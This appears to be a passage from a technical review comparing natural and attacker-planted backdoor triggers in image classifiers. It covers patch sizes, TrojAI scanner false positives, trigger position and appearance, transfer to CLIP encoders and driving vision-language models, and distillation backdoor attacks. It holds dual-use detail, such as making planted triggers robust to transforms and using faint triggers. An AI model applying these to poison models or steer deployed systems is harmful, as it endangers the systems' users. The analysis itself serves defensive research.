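The survey's main example of patch size is a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. It changes about 484 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or just under 1%, which is equal in area to a 22 × 22 square. With this patch, the model gave the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images.

Tao and colleagues compare this patch with a trigger planted in an earlier study. The planted trigger covers about 48 × 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image, so the natural one is about a fifth of its size. The natural trigger also works on images of every class, whereas the attacker had stamped the planted one only on images of one class. The researchers conclude that the natural trigger is easier to exploit.

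The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sizes come from different processes. The search for the natural trigger penalised large patterns, while the attacker was free to choose any size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model, and the natural patch is 484 times as large as that. A better test would run the same search on the clean and the poisoned model and compare the smallest patterns it finds. In the preprint, Tao and colleagues listed among their main findings that natural triggers are smaller than injected ones. The corresponding finding in the 2024 paper omits this claim.

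Liu and colleagues found a 25 × 25 patch that makes a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. If the model uses 224 × 224 images, the patch covers about 1.2% of the picture. The turtle-to-kangaroo trigger that Tao, Shen and colleagues found with pixel-level inversion covers 1.6% and has a 70% success rate. Their CIFAR-10 triggers average 44 pixels, which is 4.3% of a 32 × 32 picture but would be less than 0.1% of an ImageNet one, so percentages from the two datasets are hard to compare.

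The universal patch on VGG16 is smaller and more successful than the two label-specific patches on ImageNet models, even though those had the easier task. Differences in search methods and targets may explain this, as may the label-specific patches' particular source classes. The VGG16 patch also illustrates the survey's argument, so it is unlikely to be typical.

Trimming a large trigger does not give the same result as searching for a small one. Tao, Shen and colleagues cut the Neural Cleanse trigger for turtles and kangaroos to its strongest 822 pixels, the size of their own trigger, and it then worked on 22% of turtles instead of 28%. Across their tests, trimming Neural Cleanse triggers to the size of their own lowered success rates by 26% on average.

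### Clean models in the TrojAI competition

A second count comes from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The organisers train many classifiers, poison some of them, and ask contestants to find the poisoned ones. Because the organisers know which models are clean, they can tell when a scanner wrongly flags a clean model as poisoned. A natural trigger in the model may have caused the error.

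The training set for the second round included 552 clean models. Liu and colleagues, who developed a method for separating the two kinds of trigger, write that up to 40% of these models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. The figure matches their results for ABS, which flagged 218 of the 552, or 39%, when they limited patches to 900 pixels, the area of a 30 × 30 square. They used other limits in later rounds.

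| TrojAI round | Clean models | Largest patch allowed | Clean models flagged by ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 552 | 900 pixels | 218 (39%) |
| 3 | 504 | 1,600 pixels | 208 (41%) |
| 4 | 504 | 1,200 pixels | 355 (70%) |

The result depends heavily on the limit. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 3,200 pixels in round 2, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models, or over 72%. They tried such a large limit because the polygons that the organisers had planted in the poisoned models ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner that has to find the largest of them must also accept large patterns in clean models. ABS's separate search for triggers that act like photo filters flagged 293 of the same 552 models, or 53%.

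These percentages don't measure the same thing as the survey by Tao and colleagues. The TrojAI triggers are label-specific, so each one only has to work on one source class. The scanner also had few images, 10 to 20 per class in rounds 2 and 3 and only 2 to 5 in round 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rate in round 4 to this shortage, since it is easy to find a pattern that works on a few images by chance. A pattern that fails on new images isn't a natural trigger, and such patterns may account for some of the 218 models flagged in round 2.

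The TrojAI organisers made their images by pasting artificial traffic signs onto photographs of streets, and some classes differ only in a small symbol in the middle of the sign. In one clean model, two classes are blue octagons with different symbols. ABS found a patch that makes the model classify the first as the second, and the patch resembles the second class's symbol. A person who saw that symbol on the sign might well reclassify it too, so the patch arguably fails the condition that human perception stay the same. Models with such similar classes should have more small natural triggers than models whose classes all look different.

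Liu and colleagues also ran ABS on 17 clean ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch's collection, and it flagged 7 of them (41%). Tao and colleagues report natural triggers in all 20 of the ImageNet models they took from the same collection. The two results are compatible because ABS looked only for patches and first narrowed down the possible target labels, whereas Tao and colleagues also searched for other kinds of trigger.

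### Success at different sizes

A fixed limit counts some patterns and excludes others, even though a slightly smaller patch usually works only slightly less well. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by measuring success over a range of sizes. They tested five ImageNet models: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each size, they pasted a patch at random positions on 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the model gave the target label. With 400 images, the margin of error for each size is at most about five percentage points.

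The success rate rises with the share of the image that the patch covers, both for patches computed on a single model and for patches computed on several models at once. There is therefore no natural patch size at which a model goes from safe to vulnerable, and the size of the trigger depends on the success rate one requires.

The experiment also had a control that the survey and the TrojAI counts lack. Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster onto the images and measured how often the models classified them as "toaster". A correctly working model should do so when the picture is large enough. The computed patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. The difference between the two curves measures the weakness better than the patches' success rate alone, because it excludes cases in which the model merely recognises an added object. Such a control would have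 been most useful for the survey's composite trigger.

Brown and colleagues note that their patches had to be much larger than the changes that suffice for a single image. They cite a study in which changing one pixel, 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, changed the label of most images, but the pixel could differ between images and any wrong label counted as a success. Their own patches had to produce one particular label on every image, from any position. The VGG16 patch in the survey also had to produce one label on all images, but it could stay in the same place. It covered just under 1% of the picture, which may not be enough for a patch that has to work anywhere.

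## Where the patch must sit and what it looks like

A pattern that works in one part of an image may fail elsewhere. Position could help separate injected triggers from natural ones, because an attacker who poisons training data often stamps the trigger in the same place on every image. The model may then learn to respond to it only there. Appearance could help too, since the attacker can freely choose what the trigger looks like.

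### Moving an injected trigger

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how much the position of a planted pattern matters. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 data in which a quarter of the images carried a 3 × 3 black and grey square, always in the same corner. With the square in that corner, the attack's success rate was 100% on images from outside the target class. Moving the square two or three pixels reduced the rate to below 50%.

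The order of the training steps probably contributed to this. Training software commonly crops and shifts images at random so that the model learns to ignore position. Li and colleagues cropped and shifted the images before stamping the square on them, so the square stayed in the same place while the objects moved.

In a second experiment, they mirrored, shrank and shifted the poisoned images after stamping them. They transformed the clean training images the same way, so that the black border left by shrinking could not itself become a trigger. The table gives the success rates for VGG-19 first and ResNet-34 second.

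| Change to the test image | Trigger trained in one place | Trigger trained with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1%, 0.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and shifted | 22.7%, 14.9% | 100%, 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and shifted | 1.6%, 1.5% | 100%, 100% |

Shrinking also blurs the square, so these figures mix the effects of position and appearance. They still show that an attacker can remove the weakness without lowering the success rate. When the researchers printed some stamped images and photographed them from different distances, the more robust trigger also worked, but the ordinary one failed.

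Other attacks vary the position by design. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor whose triggers are random patterns at random locations. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) includes a version with the pattern in all four corners. *SFIBA* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that a moved trigger stops working, but the argument assumes a simplified classifier that compares images pixel by pixel. The results with random changes show that this conclusion does not hold for every injected trigger.

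### Moving a natural patch

A pattern computed on a clean model can be more sensitive to position than the planted square. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) computed 42 × 42 pixel patches for the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. The patches covered 2% of the image and sat near the corners, away from the main object. Karmon and colleagues first made each patch for one photograph and one position. Most of these patches produced the target label, but shifting them by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence.

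The researchers then used random placement to make universal patches for 14 target labels. They made one set limited to valid colours and another whose pixels could take any value, including values too bright or too dark for an image file. They slid the unrestricted patches across 100 new images in steps of two pixels. On average, the model gave the target label with at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions.

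Karmon and colleagues tested the valid-colour patches only in the bottom right corner. There the target became the model's top answer in 74.1% of trials, compared with 89% for the unrestricted patches. Patches seem to work less well in that corner than elsewhere. With unrestricted patches there, the model's confidence in the target reached 90% in only 43% of trials, about half the average over all positions.

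The researchers also checked whether the model's gradients reveal where the patch is. They adjusted the whole image until the original label returned, then looked for the 42 × 42 square that had changed most. For valid-colour patches, this square overlapped the patch in 0.6% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the measure. A square placed at random would overlap it about 2.7% of the time, so the method was almost useless.

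In the poisoned CIFAR-10 models, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that the most influential pixels lay mainly on the trigger. The two studies used different kinds of gradient map on different datasets, so the contrast may be unrelated to whether someone planted the pattern.

### Choosing the best position for each image

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved ready-made universal patches across ImageNet photographs. They used images that a clean ResNet-50 classified correctly and counted any wrong label as a success, so their success rates are fooling rates. For one placement rule, they used a second network to mark the object pixels and put the patch where it covered the most of them.

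| Patch and share of the image | Random position | Over the object | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 5% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar", 5% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Plate", 1.2% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 1.2% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Covering the object raised the success rate by only a few percentage points, while using the best position more than doubled it. But the last column is generous, because it counts a photograph as a success if the patch works at any one of thousands of positions. Some photographs may be so close to a change of label that a blank square would change it too, and Kimhi and colleagues report no test with one. They report about 110 million model runs, but the full grid they describe would need more than ten billion, so the sweep must have covered less than their description implies.

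Position matters much less when the attacker computes a new patch for each image and place. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) tested 8 × 8 patches at random positions outside the centre of CIFAR-10 images. They raised the error rate of a normally trained network from 9.7% to 99.8%, so better positions could have raised it very little further. These patches were neither universal nor aimed at one label, so they had to meet fewer requirements than a natural trigger.

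### Flowers that work in nine places

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), Doan, Xue and colleagues found patches that look like ordinary flowers. They trained an image generator on 945 pictures of flowers, then searched for flowers that made a clean classifier give a chosen label. The search adjusted the 128 numbers that the generator turns into a picture, not the pixels directly, so the result remained a flower. The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image and stayed in the lower right corner throughout the search.

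One of these flowers made WideResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, label 95.13% of the 50,000 validation images as "conch". When Doan and colleagues moved it to eight other positions, the success rate ranged from 91.76% at the left edge to 96.52% in the upper right corner. The rate in the centre was 94.56%, slightly lower than in the original corner. Covering the main object therefore seems to contribute little, although Doan and colleagues suggest that moving the patch can help in this way.

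The flower still worked after a much larger move than the one that disabled the planted square, even though the search that produced it had also used only one position. This doesn't prove that natural patches depend less on position, because the square covered less than 1% of a tiny image, whereas the flower covered at least 10% of a large one and had coarse shapes that don't depend on exact pixel alignment. A fairer test would plant the same flower in one corner of the training images and then move it.

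An arbitrary flower does not have this effect. Doan and colleagues pasted 256 random flowers onto 1,000 ImageNet images, with each flower covering about 20% of the image. The flowers raised the average error rate from 21.1% to 30.49%, while plain coloured patches raised it to 24.85%. These figures include every wrong label, so the share of images misclassified as any one label must have been smaller.

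### Recognisable regions in faint patterns

Some parts of a faint universal perturbation may matter more than others. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with ones computed separately for each image. Most of the experiments used a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "truck", each made up of six ImageNet classes. Both kinds of perturbation had the same size limit, either an L2 norm of about 1,530 or a maximum change of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

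Park and colleagues tested which parts of a universal pattern matter by cutting out 64 random pieces of 80 × 80 pixels and measuring the success rate of each piece alone. For patterns with the L2 limit, they first scaled all the pieces to the same strength. The most successful pieces were those in which a person could most easily recognise the target, for instance by a bird's head. Ordinary perturbations had no recognisable regions. The researchers judged this by eye and did not ask independent viewers.

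The remaining areas also had some effect in patterns with a cap on the change to any one pixel. The attack succeeded less often when the researchers erased these weaker areas or replaced them with copies of the strongest ones.

These results are compatible with the failure of the cropped CIFAR-10 patterns described earlier. Those patterns kept only a few dozen pixels, while the pieces here had 6,400, and some of them were amplified. Park and colleagues did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10, where the recognisable shape already fills most of the pattern.

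### Shifting a faint pattern

The next experiment used 256 test images and the target "bird". Park and colleagues shifted each ordinary perturbation over its own image and each universal one over all the images. Pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Beyond a shift of eight pixels, the ordinary perturbations did no better than the 10% expected by chance with ten classes when bird images are included. The universal ones lost some of their effect but stayed clearly above chance over shifts of various sizes. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

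The researchers did not vary the position during the search, so they offer another explanation. Let δ be a universal perturbation and T a shift.

1. A shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so δ should work on it, and the model should give T(x) + δ the target label.
2. Shifting the combined picture back gives x + T⁻¹(δ).
3. If shifts do not affect the model's answer, this picture also receives the target label. The shifted pattern T⁻¹(δ) therefore works on x.

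An ordinary perturbation fails at step 1, because it only has to work on the image for which it was made.

By the same argument, an injected trigger should still work after being moved, since it too works on almost every image. The planted square stopped working when moved, so one of the argument's assumptions must be false for the poisoned model, most likely the one in step 3. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image, which can provide information about how far a detail is from the edge. In training, the square always appeared at the same distance from the edge, so the poisoned model may have learned to rely on that distance.

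### What a new classifier can learn from the patterns

Park and colleagues then asked whether the recognisable patterns also contain more of the information that classifiers use. They adapted an earlier experiment by Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Take a training image and choose a new label at random.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing model give that label.
3. Store the altered image under the new label.
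4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

Most of the stored labels look wrong to a person, so the new classifier has to learn mainly from the added patterns. It reached 74.5% accuracy on the test images when trained with ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for chance. The gap was similar on CIFAR-10, at 64.3% and 23.3%. The researchers used only images on which the universal patterns had worked and cut the other training set to the same size, so failed patterns and training set size don't explain the gap.

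The accuracy fell as each pattern had to work on more images, from 57.1% for patterns computed on two images to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. The target became easy to recognise only in patterns computed on about 64 or more images. A pattern can therefore look more like a bird to a person even though a new classifier can learn less from it about what birds look like.

Sharing a fixed size limit among several images does not explain the loss of accuracy. When Park and colleagues halved the limit for single-image patterns, accuracy was 76.6%, still far above the 57.1% for two images at the full limit.

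Even the low accuracy for universal patterns was probably not an accident. A small perturbation can slightly strengthen large-scale features that any classifier would use, and this alone might lift accuracy above chance. So the researchers ran a version in which the original content pointed to the wrong label. For patterns limited by their largest change, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance.

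They also amplified a universal "bird" pattern. This raised its success rate on ordinary models, but at every strength tested the pattern had no effect on a model trained to resist perturbations. A shape that people recognise as a bird's head was evidently not enough to change that model's output.

### What the patterns look like

Many natural patches also show parts of the target. Liu and colleagues found a patch that makes a classifier label hummingbirds as juncos, and it has a junco's eyes and beak. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes and overall shapes in their patches, some of which look like miniature versions of the target. Success also depended on the target label. "Baseball" was easy to produce from almost every source class, while "volcano" was hard. The researchers suspect that a small patch can more easily imitate an object with distinctive local detail than one known by its overall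 shape, although 14 targets are too few to settle this.

Repeated searches for the same target tend to return similar features. When Park and colleagues added a penalty to make their patterns more varied, the search mostly rearranged the same shapes. This casts doubt on whether low inner products are a sign of diversity, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took them to be. Two patterns with the same animal head in different places barely match pixel by pixel, even if the model responds to the same feature in both.

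Other natural patches look like noise or like an unrelated object, and the choice affects their size. Doan and colleagues found that a flower had to cover about 10% of the image to be effective. When they dropped the requirement that the patch look natural, covering 2% was enough for a 98.1% success rate on the 14 labels from *LaVAN*. In a survey of 250 people, 90% judged the flowers natural-looking, compared with 0.4% for the *LaVAN* patches. Doan and colleagues did not produce a patch that was both small and natural-looking, and left that to future work.

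An injected trigger has no such constraint and need not be a patch or a filter. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that reduce the number of colour levels in the image. Liu and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that is triggered when two particular people appear in one picture.

The model may still require a close match to the planted pattern. In the experiment with the black and grey square, the success rate fell sharply when Li and colleagues darkened the grey pixels but did not change when they brightened them. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by training with a faint trigger, which is harder to notice in the data, and using a stronger version later.

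### Whether either property gives a trigger away

Sensitivity to position does not reliably distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. A pattern that fails after a small move could be an injected trigger trained in one corner or a natural one computed for a single spot. A pattern that keeps working could be a natural trigger, such as a flower found in a clean model, or an injected one trained with random shifts. This test is even less informative for a pattern found by a scanner, because the pattern's tolerance to movement depends partly on whether the scanner varied the position during the search.

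A patch's appearance is more useful, but only in some cases. If a small grey square sends most images to "deer", poisoning is a much better explanation than chance, because plain patches have little effect on clean models even when they are large. A beak that produces the label "junco" suggests a natural trigger, but an attacker could plant a beak too. Doan and colleagues found a flower that produces "conch" in a clean model, although that pairing looks like an attacker's arbitrary choice.

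The grey square is also strong evidence only if the investigator has the attacker's actual trigger, for example from a stamped image found in the training data. If trigger inversion returns a noisy pattern, the noise may come from the search rather than the attacker.

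## Whether the same patch works on other models

An injected trigger should not work on a clean model, because that model never learned to link the trigger to the target label. A natural trigger exploits something a model learned from ordinary pictures, and other models may have learned the same thing from similar pictures. It should therefore often transfer, meaning that it also works on models that were not used to find it.

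How well a patch transfers depends heavily on whether one measures the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) or the attack success rate (the share that receive the target label). If one excludes images that the model already gave the target label, the success rate cannot exceed the fooling rate, because every success is also a changed label. The success rate can be much lower, so a patch may greatly reduce a second model's accuracy and still be useless as a trigger for it.

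### Fooling rates across six ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and tested each one on all six, using the 50,000 validation images and the pixel limit of 10. Each row of the table gives the fooling rates of one perturbation.

| Pattern computed for | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
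| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% |

On average, a pattern fools the network used to compute it on 84% of images and the other five networks on 52%. The patterns that work best on their own network are not the ones that transfer best. VGG-F's pattern fools VGG-F on 93.7% of images but VGG-16 on only 42.1%. VGG-16's pattern fools VGG-16 on 78.3% of images and each of the other networks on at least 55.8%.

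The researchers did not report which labels the other networks gave. They found a handful of dominant labels in GoogLeNet's output, but a pattern could push another network towards different ones. The pattern made for GoogLeNet changes VGG-16's label for 39.2% of images, so no single label can have gained more than that share, but the largest gain could be much smaller.

The six networks date from 2015 or earlier, and all were trained on the same ImageNet images. The test therefore varied the architecture but not the training data.

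### Faint patterns on CLIP encoders

Newer tests use models that differ in both respects. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. The encoders turn each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, the user writes a short description of each label, and the model picks the description whose list is closest to the picture's. Several groups have trained such encoders on their own data.

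Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single faint pattern that disrupts many of these encoders. For an image encoder E, they minimised the average of

sim(E(x + v), E(x))

over ImageNet pictures, where sim measures how similar the two outputs are and no value of v may exceed 12 on the 0 to 255 scale. The search pushes each picture's output away from where it was and has no target label. Huang and colleagues drew on up to 64 encoders for the search and tested the result on nine others, five from OpenAI and four from other groups.

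Their "attack success rate" is the share of the original score that the model loses, which differs from both a fooling rate and a targeted success rate. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the rate is 50%. The table gives the loss of accuracy, averaged over the nine unseen encoders.

| Encoders available to the search | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
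| 1 | 31.2% | 72.7% | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 86.6% | 97.5% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 86.9% | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 87.6% | 97.8% | 75.6% |

Adding encoders helped, though the last doubling raised the average by only two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, an encoder that normally classifies 90% of the pictures correctly would fall to about 11%, close to the accuracy of guessing.

Patterns computed on other kinds of models can also lower the accuracy of CLIP encoders. Huang and colleagues tested several patterns from earlier studies. One, computed on a group of ordinary image classifiers, removed 50.8% of the encoders' accuracy on average, slightly more than the pattern computed on a single CLIP encoder.

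The patterns also affected four vision-language models, which use an image encoder to write captions or answer questions about a picture. The search had used none of their encoders. The pattern from 64 encoders lowered the caption score on MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs, by 28.6% for MiniGPT-4 and by 64.1% for BLIP2. It lowered MiniGPT-4's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about pictures, by only 4.0%. Huang and colleagues also computed targeted patterns and show one that steers the models' answers towards a chosen description. Their main comparison uses untargeted patterns because the earlier methods had no target.

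Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on a simulated bus shelter and a simulated billboard to make three driving models recommend something unsafe, such as turning towards a barrier. A patch succeeded in 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames on the model it was made for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% on the other two. The paper's headline transfer rates of 73% to 91% are higher because they are the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one.

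These figures are weak evidence about targeted transfer in classifiers, because each patch had to work in only one scene and several answers counted as unsafe, such as both "accelerate" and "maintain speed" at the pedestrian crossing. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the strongest transfer to CLIP-based encoders that two of the models share, but in their comparison of the models they list a Qwen-VL encoder for one of the two.

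### One target label across CIFAR-10 models

Tao and colleagues measured targeted transfer among eight clean CIFAR-10 classifiers from one code repository. Using 100 images, they searched for patterns that worked on a VGG-13, a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet at once, which made the patterns less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one model. They then tested the patterns on the other five models.

The four patterns were a patch and a style change, each in a universal and a label-specific version. All four were meant to make a classifier predict label 3, which is "cat" in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering. The label-specific versions only had to do this for images of dogs, label 5.

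Most success rates on the five unseen models were above 70%. The universal style change did worse on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3, which gave the target label to about half the test set. The universal rates include pictures of cats, so the baseline is about 10%.

Cats and dogs are probably an easy pair, since the pixel-level searches described earlier needed far fewer pixels to turn cats into dogs than cars into ships. Tao and colleagues tried only one target label in this test, so their results do not show whether a pattern for a harder target would transfer as well.

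Another test used three models, each trained on a random 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data. A patch was computed on each model for the same source and target class, then tested on the other models. The rates appear to be label-specific.

| Tested on | Patch from model 0 | Patch from model 1 | Patch from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.20% | 85.90% | 81.60% |
| Model 1 | 93.20% | 91.80% | 80.90% |
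| Model 2 | 96.30% | 91.50% | 93.10% |

On average, a patch succeeded on 93% of images on its own model and 88% on the other two. Model 0's patch worked better on model 2 than model 2's own patch did. All three patches were mostly blue, which suggests that the three searches found much the same weakness.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is an important factor in natural triggers. Both tests are consistent with this, but neither isolates the data as the cause. Two random 80% subsets share about four-fifths of their pictures, so the three models were trained on largely the same images. All the models in both tests were trained on CIFAR-10. A stronger test would include models trained on other pictures of the same ten classes. If the dataset matters, the patches should work less well on those models.

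Huang and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, though it concerns how the patterns look. Those computed on CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures resemble such pictures.

### One target label across ImageNet networks

Targeted patches transferred much less well in a larger test on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) computed one patch for each of ten target labels, including "banana", "sock" and "typewriter keyboard". Each patch measures 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture. The researchers optimized each patch on 20 pictures to work on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet at once, varying its position and angle. They then pasted every patch onto 5,000 other pictures, again with random shifts and rotations.

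The table shows the three networks used in the search and three ordinary networks left out of it. Success rates cover all 5,000 pictures, including the few already in the target class.

| Network | In the search? | Accuracy without and with a patch | Target is the top answer | Target is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2%, 11.3% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7%, 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
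| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0%, 9.4% | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7%, 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7%, 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Inception-v3 | no | 69.6%, 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |

A patch's effect on accuracy and its success in producing the target label need separate figures. The patches lowered MobileNet's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, but the model gave the target label to only 1.7% of the pictures, so the patches failed as triggers there.

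The patches still pushed the unseen networks toward the target label. On GoogLeNet, the target label was among the top ten answers for 48.2% of the pictures, compared with about 1% expected for a label chosen at random, but some other label usually ranked higher.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from covering 5% of the picture. Pintor and colleagues compared their patches with randomly generated ones on 127 models. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures closely predicted its accuracy on pictures with random patches. The computed patches weakened this relationship, so they did more than hide part of the image.

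Pintor and colleagues give detailed results for nine more unseen models, including some trained on far more data and some trained to resist perturbations. Targeted success rates on these models range from 0.3% to 10.4%.

The ImageNet patches may have transferred less well than the CIFAR-10 patches for several reasons. A target label has to outrank 999 others on ImageNet but only nine on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet patches also had to work in many positions and at many angles, and they were weaker from the start, with an average success rate of 43% on the networks used in the search. But this initial weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because their average success rate fell to about a sixth of that, 7%, on the three ordinary unseen networks, while the CIFAR-10 patches kept most of their effect.

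### Backdoor triggers on clean models

If natural patterns can transfer, backdoor triggers that an attacker computes using a model may also work on clean models. A trigger-only test checks this by applying the trigger to a model with no backdoor.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao ran this test on attacks against distillation, where a small "student" model imitates a large "teacher". One of these attacks, ADBA, plants a backdoor in the teacher that is meant to pass to the student. It simulates distillation with a stand-in student and computes a trigger that pushes images towards the target label. ADBA's code is not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. The figures below are for that version and include only images from outside the target class.

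The table compares ADBA's trigger with the "weak" trigger that Wang and Zhao designed for their own attack. ImageNet-50 consists of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

| Trigger and dataset | Success on a clean ResNet-34 | Success on a backdoored ResNet-34 | Accuracy, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41% | 97.64% | 90.63%, 73.75% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.18% | 90.09% | 74.09%, 27.34% |
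| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.89% | 99.97% | 90.63%, 87.97% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.76% | 99.92% | 74.09%, 71.72% |

On CIFAR-10, planting the ADBA backdoor in the teacher raised the trigger's success rate by only about three percentage points. In response distillation, where the student copies the teacher's output probabilities, the trigger succeeded more often on each of three clean students than on the student of the same architecture that had learned from the backdoored teacher. It succeeded on 95.33% to 96.40% of images with the clean students and on 91.62% to 95.63% with the backdoored teacher's students.

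Wang and Zhao repeated the comparison with two other distillation methods. The lowest rate for a clean student was 85.36%, and clean students had the higher rate in six of the nine comparisons overall.

A paper could accurately report that an attack succeeds on 95% of images after distillation even if no backdoor reached the student model. Subtracting the success rate on a clean model gives only the attack's net effect, because retraining can weaken a model's natural response to the pattern while adding a planted one.

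Unlike in the tests with overlapping training data, Wang and Zhao trained the teachers on one half of the data and the clean students on the other half, so the trigger's effect did not depend on teachers and students having seen the same pictures. But the students were not fully independent, because they also learned from a clean teacher's outputs.

The ADBA result did not hold on ImageNet-50, where the trigger succeeded on only 0.77% to 1.36% of images with clean students. Wang and Zhao attribute the difference to the larger images. The backdoored teacher's accuracy had fallen to 27.34%, so its 90.09% trigger success rate is weaker evidence of a genuine backdoor than the trigger-only test alone would suggest.

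They also measured how much the trigger raised the share of images given the target label, compared with the same model's answers to ordinary images, which helps to explain the collapse. For the backdoored ImageNet-50 teacher, the rise was only 17.63 percentage points. The model must therefore have given the target label to roughly 73% of ordinary images, although only 2% belonged to that class, so most of the apparent success did not depend on the trigger. A published success rate needs to be compared with both the trigger's success rate on a clean model and the share of ordinary images that the backdoored model gives the target label.

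The BackWeak trigger does well against both, but its low success rate on the clean teacher is partly by design, because the search that produces it stops pushing towards the target label whenever success on that teacher exceeds 5%. Clean students are a better test because the search did not use them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rates on them ranged from 3.38% to 4.54%. The rates also stayed below 5% when Wang and Zhao started from a VGG-16 teacher.

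With a RegNetY teacher, however, the trigger reached 10.31% on the clean teacher and 13.12% on one clean student. For that student, the target label's share rose by 11.18 points, just over the tolerance of 10 in Wang and Zhao's definition of a weak trigger. A trigger-only test therefore needs more than one clean model.

One would expect an injected trigger to work much better in a backdoored model than in a clean one. A plain white square of 5 × 5 pixels came closest to this pattern. It raised the target label's share by 0.59 points in a clean ResNet-34 and succeeded on 98.50% of images after Wang and Zhao planted it as a backdoor.

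Wang and Zhao also weakened the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10 by increasing the penalty on its size. As the trigger's effect on the clean teacher fell from 85 points to 55, its success on the backdoored teacher fell from 97.64% to 90.77%. With the strongest penalty, it had no effect on the clean teacher and succeeded on only 8.09% of images with the backdoored one. They conclude that ADBA depends on the trigger's natural effect. But the penalty also makes the trigger fainter, so the backdoored model may have had too little to learn from.

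Their other example is SCAR, an attack whose backdoor is supposed to stay dormant in the teacher and become active in the student. Wang and Zhao suspected that its trigger was a universal perturbation that the teacher had learned to ignore. They tested this with a simplified version that plants no backdoor. They computed a faint pattern using a clean teacher and a clean student, then trained a new teacher to give the correct label even when the pattern is present.

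When the pattern could change pixel values by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, this teacher gave the target label to only 1.51% of images with the pattern, while its students gave it to 84% to 88%. The students had not learned to ignore the pattern. When Wang and Zhao reduced the limit to 8, the students' rates fell below 5%.

The simplified version shows only that SCAR could work this way. Wang and Zhao cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence. When SCAR's developers replaced the computed trigger with a simple patch, the attack failed completely.

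## Why one pattern can send most inputs to one label

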